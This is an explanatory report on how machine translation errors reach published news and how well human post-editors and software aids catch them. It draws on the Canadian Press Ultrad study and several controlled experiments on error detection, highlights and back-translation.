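In translation, a hallucination is output with no basis in the source text, such as an invented sentence. Voss reports that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found hallucination rates between 33 and almost 60 per cent in 2025, across 17 models and 11 language pairs. Machine translation would be close to useless for news if it hallucinated this often in everyday use.

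Alibaba's percentages almost certainly do not reflect the everyday error rate. On Tencent's real-world texts, omissions and additions together affected 5.5 per cent of outputs, and even Tencent's previous model had a rate well below Alibaba's lowest. The two companies tested different models and may define errors differently, but the most likely explanation for the gap is the choice of test material. Researchers often select difficult items, as the WMT organisers did in 2025, because strong models all do well on easy ones. If Alibaba chose sentences that had already made models hallucinate, its percentages show how models compare on those sentences and cannot be applied to a normal day's articles.

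A single rate also hides differences between languages, so *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) gives separate rates for each model and translation direction. An editor working from Tamil should not rely on a rate measured on German.

### The errors that matter most in news

One wrong name in a crime report does more harm than several clumsy phrases. Most general tests of machine translation combine both kinds of error in a single score, so a system can improve its score without making fewer of the errors that lead to corrections or legal complaints.

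A reviewer may need the source text to notice a mistranslated name. Tencent's older model translated a person's name, Xia Yuyu, as "summer rains" that had touched the hearts of countless Chinese people. The English sentence is odd but grammatical, and a reviewer who reads only the English might think it was poetic. In Tencent's error breakdown, this would count as a mistranslation, along with every other wrong meaning.

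Numbers and negation have the same problem. Voss gives the example of "1.000", which means one thousand in some countries and one, to three decimal places, in others. A missing "not" is just as small an error and can reverse a story's meaning. ESA raters can mark either as a major error, but the published scores do not show how often they did.

Specialised test sets come closer to measuring whether a translation correctly conveys who did what. Six such sets at WMT25 showed that leading systems still had trouble with complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. The 2026 programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, has eight. One tests whether systems assume that people in certain jobs are men when translating from Turkish, and another covers hallucinations and refusals to translate. Judging by their titles, none focuses on attribution or quotations.

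Errors in attributions and quotations can be serious but lower a general score only slightly. If a translation drops "police said", it states an allegation as fact, but a rater may see only two missing words. A loose paraphrase may be acceptable in ordinary text, but inside quotation marks it attributes words to someone who did not say them.

Contested place names are different because there may be no correct translation. "Derry" and "Londonderry" are names for the same city, and newsroom policy determines which to use. WMT now tests whether systems follow a user-supplied glossary, which is the most relevant measure here. WMT still considers translation of terminology-heavy texts far from solved, and its 2026 findings on the subject are titled *The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them*. A glossary can therefore settle the names an editor thought to include, but the reviewer has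 to catch the rest.

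## Errors that passed review at The Canadian Press

Tests of raw machine output cannot show which errors get past a reviewer. That requires the source text, the machine draft and the edited version of the same article, and newsrooms seldom share all three. The Canadian Press did so for Poirier and Roy's study of Ultrad, the agency's English-to-French translation tool. The study found that journalists rewrote the machine's French heavily and corrected at least one serious reversal of meaning. But they also missed word-for-word copies of English idioms, which then appeared in client newspapers and magazines. How often this happened is unknown, because the study gives examples but does not report what share of errors the journalists caught.

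### How Poirier and Roy compared the versions

The researchers had access to Ultrad's database from 7 February to 11 April 2022 and found 2,122 texts in it. They used two signs to identify the texts a journalist had post-edited. The title included the word *révisé* ("revised") in 178 texts, and the software had marked 624 as revised. They kept only the 148 texts that had both signs.

*Ultrad* (Poirier and Roy, 2022), a set of slides on the same project, adds that agency staff put the label in the titles specially for the researchers. Neither the slides nor the article explains how staff chose which texts to label. Staff may have picked the texts they had worked on hardest, or edited more carefully than usual because they knew researchers would study the result. Either would make the review look better than it normally was.

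Almost 1,500 texts in the database were not marked as revised, although the agency requires a journalist to revise every translation before publication. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke the rule, because the agency may never have published some of these texts, and journalists may have edited others outside Ultrad, which was separate from the system the agency uses to produce its stories.

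The researchers lined up the three versions of each article sentence by sentence to find differences. They counted how often each word occurred in the machine draft and in the edited French, and they counted sentences to see where an editor had split one or added another. They ran the edited articles through Antidote, a French grammar and style checker. They also measured length, since a French sentence much longer or shorter than expected may have gained or lost content.

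The main length measure combines the differences between a sentence's actual and expected length in characters, words and content words (those that carry meaning, unlike "the" or "of"). It takes the square root of the sum of their squares. In the simplest version, a sentence that is 12 characters, four words and three content words longer than expected scores √(12² + 4² + 3²) = 13. Several examples in the slides scored three times the average.

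### What the post-editors fixed

Most of the changes that show up in the word counts are matters of house style.

| French word | Meaning | Machine draft | After post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mme* | Ms or Mrs | 0 | 78 |
| *M.* | Mr | 2 | 241 |
| *mardi* | Tuesday | 30 | 59 |
| *mercredi* | Wednesday | 24 | 52 |
| *jeudi* | Thursday | 32 | 51 |
| *vendredi* | Friday | 40 | 55 |
| *indiquer* | to indicate | 22 | 68 |
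| *soutenir* | to maintain | 25 | 55 |
| *affirmer* | to assert | 21 | 39 |
| *province* | province | 67 | 43 |

The agency's style guide requires courtesy titles, and post-editors added more than two per article on average. That is surprisingly many, given that the tool already included a step to adapt Google's output to the agency's style. Poirier and Roy suggest that a model trained on the agency's own English and French copy could handle these repetitive corrections. Editors might then have more time for sentences they can check only by comparing them with the English.

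Editors added weekdays because a story marked "today" may appear in the next day's newspaper. For example, one editor replaced *aujourd'hui* ("today") with *mercredi* ("Wednesday") in a report on a press conference. The counts measure how much more often the edited articles named a day, but not whether it was always the right day.

English and French journalists differ in the verbs they use to report speech. English-language reporters prefer "said" because it is neutral, and forms of "say" occur 802 times in the source texts. The agency's French guide describes the equivalent, *dire*, as dull and offers more than 80 alternatives. So where Payne "said" that a recording would be distressing, the edited French has *a prévenu*, "warned". This is not an error under MQM because the instructions for the job authorise it. But some of the alternatives add a judgement that the English lacks. For example,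 *prétendre* usually implies that the speaker's claim is doubtful.

Post-editors also moved away from the English sentence structure. In the machine draft, 96 per cent of the matched pairs had one English sentence and one French sentence, compared with 86 per cent after post-editing. In a story about President Biden calling for Vladimir Putin's removal, the machine kept the call and the quotation in one sentence, as in the English. The post-editor gave the quotation its own sentence and added that Biden was speaking in Warsaw.

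In the same analysis, the machine draft had no segment without a counterpart in the other language, which suggests that Google Translate neither dropped nor invented whole sentences in these 148 articles. The edited version had 114 unmatched segments. Poirier and Roy think that editors had added background or reorganised the information, but could not tell which. A sentence that an editor had cut could also leave a segment unmatched, so the figure may include some omissions.

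The most important correction was to the sentence about Lich. The machine translation said the suspect had refused bail, and the post-editor corrected it to say the court had denied it. Another editor corrected the line "And now most mandates are lifting", which was about mask rules. The machine translation used *mandats*, which means warrants or terms of office in French. The edited version says that the obligation to wear a mask has ended *à plusieurs endroits au pays*, "in several places in the country". This is clearly better, but it changes "most" to "several". A strict bilingual assessor might mark that as a small accuracy error, unless the editor knew that "several" was closer to the truth.

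### What they missed, and what they added

Poirier and Roy describe five passages that were still faulty after post-editing.

One error comes from the sentence "Bill C-11 updates sections of a previous bill," in a story about Canada's online streaming bill. The machine translation used *sections*, and the post-editor left it. In French, the numbered parts of a law are *articles*, and a *section* is a division of a text in general. Poirier and Roy call the error crude and serious, and suggest that the editor missed it because of priming, the influence of the machine's wording, since the French and English words look alike. "Serious" seems too strong, because a reader of the French would still understand that one bill amends parts of another, and the English may have used "sections" loosely.

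A story about Alberta politics has two copied idioms in one sentence. Peter Guthrie, a member of the provincial legislature, said that a party decision "reeks of desperation" and that it was time "to call an immediate leadership race". The edited French has *pue le désespoir*, literally "stinks of despair", and *appeler une course à la direction*, where *appeler* is the verb for calling a person or making a phone call. French speakers would normally "launch" such a contest. Poirier and Roy class both phrases as "natural hallucinations", but they are calques rather than inventions, and readers could probably work them out.

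The first of these is more awkward for an editor because it is inside quotation marks, so it attributes to Guthrie a phrase that the researchers did not find in any French dictionary they consulted. In the slides, Poirier and Roy suggest paraphrasing him by saying that he considers it a desperate decision (*une décision désespérée*), though this loses some of the original's contempt.

In the third passage, the post-editor noticed a problem but only partly fixed it. The machine translated "There is a growing chorus of athlete complaints" using *un chœur croissant de plaintes*, but *chœur*, the word for a choir, does not work as a metaphor in French. The editor changed this to *un concert de voix grandissant de plaintes*, roughly "a growing concert of voices of complaints". *Concert* is the right image, but the rest of the phrase is clumsy and repetitive. The researchers suggest dropping the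 metaphor and saying that more and more athletes are complaining.

Another sentence in the Alberta story had a similar error. It said party members were due "to cast a thumbs-up or thumbs-down" on the leadership of the premier, Jason Kenney, meaning that they would vote on it. The machine's French version had them raising or lowering the thumb "on" Kenney's leadership. The post-editor changed this to a longer phrase, "show the thumb in the air or downwards" with regard to his leadership, which still described a gesture instead of a vote.

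The post-editor introduced the last error. In a story about vampire bats, the machine correctly translated "a wingspan of 7 inches" with the word *envergure*, but the post-editor expanded this to *une envergure avec les ailes ouvertes*, "a wingspan with the wings open", which is redundant. Poirier and Roy suspect the post-editor was overzealous, since the agency asks its journalists for easy, jargon-free writing. The mistake was harmless, but it means that a count of errors in published translations will include some the software didn't make.

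### From the wire to client media

Poirier and Roy then searched for the published articles. They found that four of the five faulty passages had reached the public.

| Passage | Named outlet | Outlets found, at least |
|---|---|---|
| "Sections" of a bill | La Presse | 3 |
| "Wingspan with the wings open" | Le Devoir | 2 |
| "Concert of voices" | RDS | 2 |
| "Stinks of despair" and "call" a leadership race | L'actualité | 5 |

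La Presse and Le Devoir are Montreal news organisations (La Presse is separate from the agency, despite the name), RDS is a sports broadcaster and L'actualité is a magazine. All four were still showing the faulty wording on 16 November 2022, almost eight months after they published it. The table's minimum figures add up to 12 published copies of four agency stories.

The errors probably lasted because nobody reported them. People are less likely to complain about an odd phrase than about a story that accuses them of something. Mistakes are hard to correct even when an agency knows about them. Andrea Baillie, The Canadian Press's editor-in-chief, told Patterson and Tailleur in *AI in Canadian newsrooms* that the agency's stories go to hundreds of websites, newspapers and radio stations, and that undoing an error takes days.

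The search covered only a handful of the passages that were already faulty when they left post-editing, so it cannot show how often client editors improve agency copy. But in these four stories, at least one editor at each named outlet could have fixed an awkward phrase without seeing the English, and none did.

### One apparent correction at the desk

The thumbs-up sentence was the exception. All five outlets where Poirier and Roy found the story published new wording, in which members were due to give their verdict on Kenney's leadership (*se prononcer sur le leadership de M. Kenney*). Because five newsrooms are unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently, the researchers suspect that a journalist on the agency's desk rewrote the sentence before the story went out. They could not confirm this because they had every version except the desk's.

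The correction looks less reassuring next to the rest of the article. In an English version of the story, Abbotsford News' *Two of Alberta premier’s caucus members urge him to quit*, the thumbs-up sentence comes just two sentences after Guthrie's "reeks of desperation". Whoever made the correction, perhaps a desk editor, fixed the thumbs-up sentence but not Guthrie's quote. The rewritten French sentence even uses the normal French expression, the *lancement* (launch) of a leadership race, while the faulty *appeler* remained a few lines above.

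According to the slides, the agency's desk uses Antidote, the checker the researchers used. In their tests, Antidote flagged "sections" but neither idiom in Guthrie's sentence. The desk may have received a warning about "sections" and not acted on it, used different settings, or skipped the check on that story.

The slides summarize this part of the work as one correction in five cases. That does not mean the desk catches 20 per cent of errors. The researchers chose the five cases because post-editing had failed in them, two come from the same article, and in one a person introduced the mistake.

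### What the comparison could and could not find

Poirier and Roy's methods detect accuracy errors mainly when a reviewer has already corrected them. The length measure flagged the bail sentence because the post-editor had rewritten it, so the draft and the edited French no longer matched. If the editor had left the sentence alone, the two French versions would have been identical, and the only remaining clue would have been the length of the French sentence compared with the English. That length looks normal even in the wrong version, because *a d'abord refusé* ("at first refused") is only eight characters shorter than the correct *s'est d'abord vu refuser*, which makes Lich the person whom the court turned down.

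A dropped "allegedly" or a wrong digit would change a sentence's length even less. Antidote cannot find such errors either, because it checks only the French. Poirier and Roy acknowledge a related weakness. In a story about Broadway, the machine had translated "shows" as *émissions* (broadcasts), and the post-editor had corrected it to *spectacles*. The researchers found this change by chance, since swapping one word for another hardly affects length.

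The five examples do not show that post-editors catch the serious errors and miss only clumsy phrases, even though none of the five gets a name, a number or a legal decision wrong. The study's methods were much more likely to find a surviving calque than a surviving reversal of meaning, so post-editors may have missed errors like the one in the bail sentence.

Measuring a catch rate from the same 148 articles would have required a bilingual assessor to read about 2,300 pairs of English and machine-translated segments, mark every error and check which ones the post-editor had removed. The slides mention that Antidote detected a large number of calques, but neither they nor the article gives a total.

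It is also unclear how many of the errors came from the machine. Poirier and Roy did not compare Ultrad's articles with ones that the agency's journalists had translated from scratch, and people produce calques too. Their slides cite an attack on anglicisms by the Quebec writer Arthur Buies from 1888, when journalists did all such translation by hand. They also cite an experiment by Jia and colleagues (2019), which found no difference in fluency or accuracy between post-edited and fully human translations by students working from English into Chinese.

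The researchers did not watch anyone use Ultrad. They ask whether journalists open the English first or go straight to the machine's French, but their data cannot answer this. They also don't know how many journalists avoided the tool or pasted articles into DeepL instead. In the slides, they conclude that they can't yet tell whether machine translation meets the agency's needs.

The software is also old. Ultrad used the standard version of Google Translate in early 2022, with no training on the agency's own articles. Leading language models have since outperformed such systems in translation tests, and would probably translate fewer idioms word for word. When Patterson and Tailleur interviewed Baillie more recently, The Canadian Press was still using AI for translation, with one of its journalists vetting every text, but their article does not name the product. The agency requires staff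 to treat all AI output as unvetted source material and check every word, but the errors they miss may now be of a different kind.

### Audits of other newsrooms

Poirier and Roy found only one earlier study of machine translation in a news outlet, from Salamanca, Spain. *Towards alternatives to mechanistic models of translation in contemporary journalism* (Martín Ruano, 2021) analysed science articles from a "hyperlocal" publication (covering a small area) and readers' reactions to them. News translators traditionally adapt a text so thoroughly to its new audience that it does not read like a translation. Martín Ruano argues that free translation software may be changing this, and describes the Spanish articles as machine translations with almost no post-editing.

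The Salamanca study looked at what happens when an outlet does very little checking, whereas at The Canadian Press at least two people handled each text. Together, the studies suggest that foreign-sounding phrasing can reach readers under either arrangement. They cannot be used to compare how much gets through, and the Salamanca study appeared before ChatGPT existed.

Later researchers have mostly asked journalists about their work instead of checking what they published. Nurminen and Havumetsä reviewed research on machine translation in journalism and found few studies of how journalists use it. These include passing mentions in studies of newsroom translation, a first-person account based on one journalist and a study of reporters who produce domestic news for linguistic minorities. The review mentions neither the Ultrad study nor the Salamanca one. Research on the subject is evidently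 scattered across translation studies and journalism and published in several languages, so an audit of published stories may exist that few people have noticed.

No audit of post-edited news discussed here covers translation by a general language model, although Le Monde and Les Echos now publish such translations every day. The closest work is a classroom study with the same language pair as Ultrad. De Faria Pires (2026) had a language model translate 18 British editorials into French with two prompts. One asked for more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and it produced more varied French. After master's students in translation post-edited one of the editorials, only the difference in vocabulary was still statistically significant.

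This suggests that a prompt's wording can still affect a text after a person has edited it, so an audit of a newsroom that uses a language model would need to record the prompt along with the draft. The result is weak evidence of what journalists miss, because the editors were translation students who worked on a single opinion piece.

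## Experiments on finding errors in machine translations

The Canadian Press study could not measure what share of errors reviewers caught, because nobody had counted all the errors in the machine drafts. In an experiment, researchers can count the errors beforehand, or plant some, and then see how many each reviewer corrects. Reviewers who had both the source text and the translation, but no software to point out likely errors, corrected between 44 and 78 per cent of the errors. These reviewers were students, professional translators and subject experts, but not journalists, and all the drafts came from dedicated translation systems. Software aids improved some results, though reviewers did not always prefer the most effective ones.

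### Errors in older and newer drafts

In 2016 Google launched a neural translation system to replace its statistical one, which pieced sentences together from phrases in earlier translations. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, tested whether the neural system's more natural output made errors harder to correct. In an experiment published in 2014, 43 students had post-edited a statistical translation from English into Japanese. Yamada gave a neural translation of the same text, a 486-word Wikipedia extract about Steve Jobs, to 28 students of similar English ability. These 28 were majoring in English, not translation, and had a week to complete the work as part of a take-home exam.

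| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Range among students | 41–93% | 40–90% |

The students with the neural draft caught a smaller share of the errors but left fewer than half as many.

Yamada thinks the neural errors were harder to notice because they resembled the students' own. The statistical draft contained many untranslated words, wrong particles and broken sentences, which are easy to notice. The most common error in the neural draft was a distorted meaning, as it was in the translations the students wrote from scratch.

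In one sentence, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" after Apple failed to deliver a new operating system. The Japanese translation meant that Amelio had moved to NeXT, as if changing jobs. It read naturally, and most students did not correct it. That sentence contained 38 per cent of the errors remaining after post-editing.

In another sentence, Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story* in the English, but "became a member" in the software's translation. Students often changed this, but some wrote that he had "invested money", which is plausible but wrong. Someone reading only the Japanese would have been more likely to notice the machine's error than these students' error.

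The evidence that errors in neural translations are harder to correct is suggestive at best. Each of the ten major errors counts for ten percentage points of a student's catch rate, so one difficult sentence can account for the whole difference between the two groups. In the conclusion, Yamada reports no significant difference in correction rates. The students also rated the two tasks as about equally demanding, even though they changed less of the neural text. They put the effort at 75 per cent of that of translating from scratch for the statistical draft and 79 per cent for the neural one.

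For comparison, Yamada uses 85 per cent as a professional standard, a figure from a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes of post-editing from English into Italian. In that study too, many of the errors that survived were accuracy errors, while fluency errors decreased.

### Subject knowledge and translation skill

A more recent experiment compared reviewers who knew the subject with reviewers who knew translation. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had both groups correct French translations of English abstracts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The drafts came from DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation. The reviewers were sixteen NLP researchers and four people from translation and linguistics, whom Minder and colleagues call translators, although some were students or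 professors. The reviewers corrected 337 drafts in all, but the detailed error count covers only the 24 that both groups edited.

| Result of post-editing | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Machine error changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Machine error left as it was | 68 | 131 |
| Correct passage changed to another correct version | 99 | 49 |
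| Correct passage made wrong | 33 | 26 |

The experts caught 72 per cent of the errors and the translators caught 54 per cent. Both groups were about equally likely to change an error without fixing it, so most of the gap comes from errors the translators left untouched. The translators may not have noticed these errors, or may not have known enough about the field to question them. Wrong technical terms made up 36 to 46 per cent of the machine errors, depending on the system, and a translator without the background can easily accept a term that no specialist would use.

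The experts also made more unnecessary changes than the translators, and some of these did harm. A quarter of the 131 errors in the experts' finished texts were new, compared with about one in seven of the 190 in the translators' texts. Meaning errors, including omissions, made up a larger share of the errors the experts left, but since the experts left fewer errors overall, they did not necessarily leave more meaning errors.

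This comparison exaggerates the value of general subject knowledge, because Minder and colleagues encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own papers. An author already knows what each sentence was supposed to mean. The newsroom equivalent is a reporter who can read the target language and checks the translation of their own story. An editor who covers the same beat has less of this advantage, and an editor handling a colleague's breaking news may have none. The study also had only four translators, so one person could greatly affect the results. All the critical errors in the translators' work came from a single text by one participant.

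DeepL produced the best drafts, but the corrected Systran texts scored higher on average (89.7) than the corrected DeepL texts (84.5), on a scale where a perfect translation scores 100. This difference could be due to chance, since the 24 texts were divided among three systems.

In the human assessment, the experts improved the translations by about 26 points and the translators by 16. COMET, an automatic quality score, showed an improvement of less than one point for both groups. An editor who used COMET as a cheaper way to measure reviewers' work might wrongly conclude that checking the translations was not worthwhile.

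In a 2020 experiment by Schumacher, which Poirier and Roy summarise, 28 translation students produced French versions of three English texts. They translated one from scratch and post-edited machine drafts of the other two, a statistical one from Bing and a neural one from DeepL. Marks for the post-edited texts were slightly higher and varied less. Students who were weak at translating from scratch did better when they post-edited, while the strongest students did worse.

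A decent draft gives weak translators sentences they could not have written, but strong translators may keep phrases from it that they would never have chosen. Some of the pattern may also be statistical, because a student who had an unusually bad day when translating from scratch would probably do better on the next task whatever the method, and one who had an unusually good day would probably do worse. The marks measure the quality of the whole text, so the experiment does not show whether strong students missed more errors. Schumacher notes that differences in method, languages and sample make studies of post-editing hard to compare, which is one reason not to average catch rates across them.

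If the pattern holds for journalists, a newsroom's best bilingual writer may not be the one who gains the most from a machine draft. That writer might do better starting from the original when the piece is short and has a distinctive style.

### How much of the source language a reviewer needs

Knowing some of the source language protects readers from translation errors less than people might expect. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, DC. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were faulty. Visitors rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish. The faulty translations came from language models, including GPT-4, and in some cases the researchers had altered the Spanish to provoke mistakes.

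In one message, the writer described stepping on letters and signs in many languages (*pisé*, "I stepped on"), but the English translation began "Write letters". One picture showed lettering on a floor and the other showed sticky notes on a wall, so anyone who trusted the translation would probably choose the wrong picture.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed both accuracy and fluency errors, while the 353 with some Spanish noticed only fluency errors. Those with no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than a correct one. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but the type of error had no significant effect on their confidence.

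The result for visitors who knew no Spanish is surprising, because other English speakers could see the fluency errors from the English alone. But this group had only 63 visitors, and each saw one of the three types of error, so only about 21 saw the fluency errors. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in a group that small. A professional editor would presumably notice "a bristle instrument in a showcase" where the Spanish describes a stringed instrument.

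The result for visitors with some Spanish comes from far more people and is more relevant to newsrooms. Like the Finnish journalists who relied on French or Spanish to judge translations from Italian, these visitors could recognise parts of the original but did not notice when the translation had changed its meaning. Visitors who had been misled were more likely to say they had compared the two texts, but comparing them did not help unless they knew the language well.

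### Highlighting suspect words

Even a fluent bilingual reviewer has to decide which parts of a translation to check most closely. Quality estimation software can highlight the words most likely to be wrong, and developers produce these highlights in two main ways.

One way to find errors is to train a separate model on translations in which people have marked the errors. Given a new source text and its translation, the model predicts which words a person would mark and how serious each error would be. The other way is to measure the translation system's uncertainty. The software runs the system ten times on the same sentence, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and records the probability the system gives to each word of the translation. If a word's probability varies widely from run to run, the software highlights the word. This method needs no human error markings,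 but it needs access to the inside of the translation system.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in an experiment with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them post-edited the main set of texts, half into Italian and half into Dutch, and the others prepared materials or assessed the results. The texts were English medical abstracts and social media posts totaling about 6,800 words. The drafts came from NLLB, an open translation system from Meta.

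Each translator worked in one of four conditions, with three people per condition in each language. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights from a trained model, and the third saw highlights based on the translation system's uncertainty. To test how useful near-ideal highlights would be, the fourth group saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when correcting the same draft.

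None of the highlights made the translators consistently faster. Individual speed mattered more, and people who had been slow in a warm-up task stayed slow. On medical texts, about two-thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them than without, taking up to twice as long. On social media posts, the same proportion were faster with highlights, working up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term may send the translator off to check it, whereas an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix.

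Translators working into Italian changed more of the text when it had highlights (12 to 16 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent without them), while those working into Dutch changed less (9 to 11 per cent, compared with 14 per cent). The researchers suspect a cultural difference, but individual habits could also explain some of it, since few people worked in each condition.

More editing did not reliably mean fewer errors. Other professionals assessed a sample of 148 segments, mostly single sentences, and found the following numbers of major errors:

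| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 55 | 39 |
| Post-edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| With human highlights | 6 | 32 |
| With trained-model highlights | 28 | 30 |
| With uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |

The figures for post-edited texts are averages for three translators. Texts edited with uncertainty highlights had the worst result in Italian and the best in Dutch, while those edited with human highlights had the best in Italian and the worst in Dutch. A newsroom could not use these figures to choose a tool, but they show that people can leave more errors with highlights than without, even when they change more of the text.

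The benefit was clearest in a test of serious errors. Before the experiment, the researchers planted 13 of these in the drafts, for example by removing a negation or changing a name. Six translators in each condition had the chance to correct each one.

| Planted error | No highlights | Human highlights | Trained model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
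| Wrong name | 50% | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| "No" missing from "no significant differences" | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

Without help, professionals who knew they were checking a machine translation left more than half of the planted errors uncorrected. The totals are reasonably informative because each covers 78 chances to correct an error. The figures for single errors are much less informative because each translator accounts for 17 percentage points.

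Names and numbers are common in news, and highlights seem to have helped with both. They did not help with the missing negation, although both kinds of software had highlighted that passage in Italian and Dutch. Software can only highlight words that are there, so when "no" is missing, it has to highlight the words around the gap, which look normal. A dropped "allegedly" would probably cause the same difficulty.

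Highlighting an error also doesn't ensure that someone will correct it. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators corrected only 60 per cent of them. Several complained that many highlights marked things that weren't mistakes, and some of them stopped paying attention to the highlights and checked every sentence instead. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the translators with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, so reviewers' opinions of a tool are a poor substitute for counting errors.

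Companies are now building error highlights into their products. DeepL's *One model to translate, one model to evaluate* describes a tool that shows the source text and translation side by side and labels possible errors as critical, major or minor. A separate model checks the translation, so that no model checks its own work. The reviewer can edit the passage or dismiss the warning. DeepL says it is still working with customers on how strict the tool should be, since fewer warnings would save reviewers work but let more errors through. It gives no figures for how many errors reviewers catch with the tool.

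Some tools also give reasons why a passage may be wrong. *TranslationCorrect* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) combines translation, predicted errors with reasons, and an editing screen. Its user test measured how demanding the work felt. That matters to someone who does it all day, but checking can feel easier without being more thorough.

### Help for people who know only one of the languages

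People who have to approve translations into a language they cannot read often use back-translation, which means using software to translate the text back into the original language. In the Canadian Press story about Lich, the faulty French would probably have come back as a statement that Lich had refused bail, and the English-speaking reporter could have spotted the change immediately.

Back-translation can also hide an error. The agency's mistaken *sections* of a bill would become "sections" again when translated back into English and would look correct. The second translation can introduce new mistakes, so a strange result does not prove that the first translation was wrong.

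*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared back-translation with quality estimation in a setting where errors can injure people. Sixty-five doctors who knew no Chinese read 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, along with Chinese versions from Google Translate. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then 35 of the doctors judged the same sentences again with a back-translation, and the other 30 did so with a software rating of whether the Chinese kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

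The main measure added the doctor's confidence rating, divided by five, for each correct decision and subtracted the same amount for each wrong one. A wrong decision therefore lost a full point at a confidence of 5 but only 0.2 at a confidence of 1. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 among doctors who saw the software verdicts, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 among those who saw back-translations.

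For the dangerous errors, the result was reversed. Among doctors who saw the back-translation, 94 per cent correctly refused to hand over a faulty translation about the doses of two antibiotics, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw the software verdict. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91 and 37 per cent.

The software's grades explain why. Bilingual doctors had judged nine of the 28 translations to carry at least a moderate risk of harm. The software gave its lowest grade to only two of these and rated two others fully consistent with the English. Overall scores rose because it was useful for confirming good translations, which made up just over half of the set. But a doctor who trusted it could give a patient dangerous instructions. The doctors also reported more confidence in the software (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6), although back-translation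 did more to prevent harm.

Back-translation can create misplaced confidence too. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, in which people used machine translation to book a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident in their messages but did not improve the translations.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested a wider range of aids on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Participants saw 20 passages of Covid-19 guidance in English and Spanish, and had to decide whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Half of the translations were safe. Each person first decided without help, then saw one of four aids and decided again.

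Two of the aids assessed the translation. One highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish, and the other was a short explanation by the language model Llama 3. The remaining two, a back-translation from Google Translate and a table of questions and answers, let people compare texts themselves.

To produce the table, a language model writes questions about the original English and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Answers that differ are marked in colour. For the Lich story, it might ask who refused bail. The answer would be "a court" from the original and "Lich" from the back-translation, a difference that is easier to notice than a changed verb in a long sentence. The method still depends on the back-translation, and it can miss an error if the model doesn't ask about it.

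| Aid | Correct final decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

All the aids except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. Highlights marked Spanish words that the participants could not read, so they unsurprisingly helped least. The table of questions had the best final score, but its lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. Its users had also started out well, and before they saw any aid they were already ahead of the highlights group on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence. Back-translation produced the largest improvement over people's first answers.

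Written explanations led to the most misplaced trust. With them, participants changed a correct decision to a wrong one almost twice as often as with back-translation. Participants still rated the explanations just as helpful as back-translation and the table, at 4.39 out of 5. A fluent explanation can be wrong in the same way as the translation, and someone who cannot read Spanish cannot tell.

With three of the four aids, participants were still better at approving good translations than at stopping bad ones. Stopping bad translations matters more to a publisher, because sending a good one to a bilingual colleague only takes some time.

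Neither experiment had a group that looked at the translations a second time without help, so some of the improvement may have come simply from looking again, though that cannot explain the differences between aids. Ki and colleagues also made their faulty translations by altering good ones and kept only examples on which their bilingual judges largely agreed. Errors in a newspaper will often be less clear-cut.

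### How far the results apply to journalists

These doctors and English speakers could read the original but not the translation, whereas some editors can read only the translation. Back-translation doesn't help a French editor who cannot read English, because the result is also in English. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that their aids would need changes for such readers. In a newsroom, back-translation is more useful to the reporter who wrote the story and wants to check a version in a language they don't know. A small outlet that publishes in several community languages could use it that way if the reporter is still available when the translation is ready.

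The catch rates come from people who had more time than a news desk does. Yamada gave the students a week and names time pressure as a factor for later experiments to control. The participants also had no headlines to write or phone calls to make. An equally skilled journalist would probably catch fewer errors on deadline, though none of these experiments shows how many fewer.

The drafts in these experiments also contained far more errors than a good system now produces. The NLP abstracts had almost 100 errors per thousand words, and the Steve Jobs text had 56. A reviewer who sees a mistake in every other sentence is constantly reminded to keep checking. Whether people stay as alert when errors are rare is a question for research on automation complacency.

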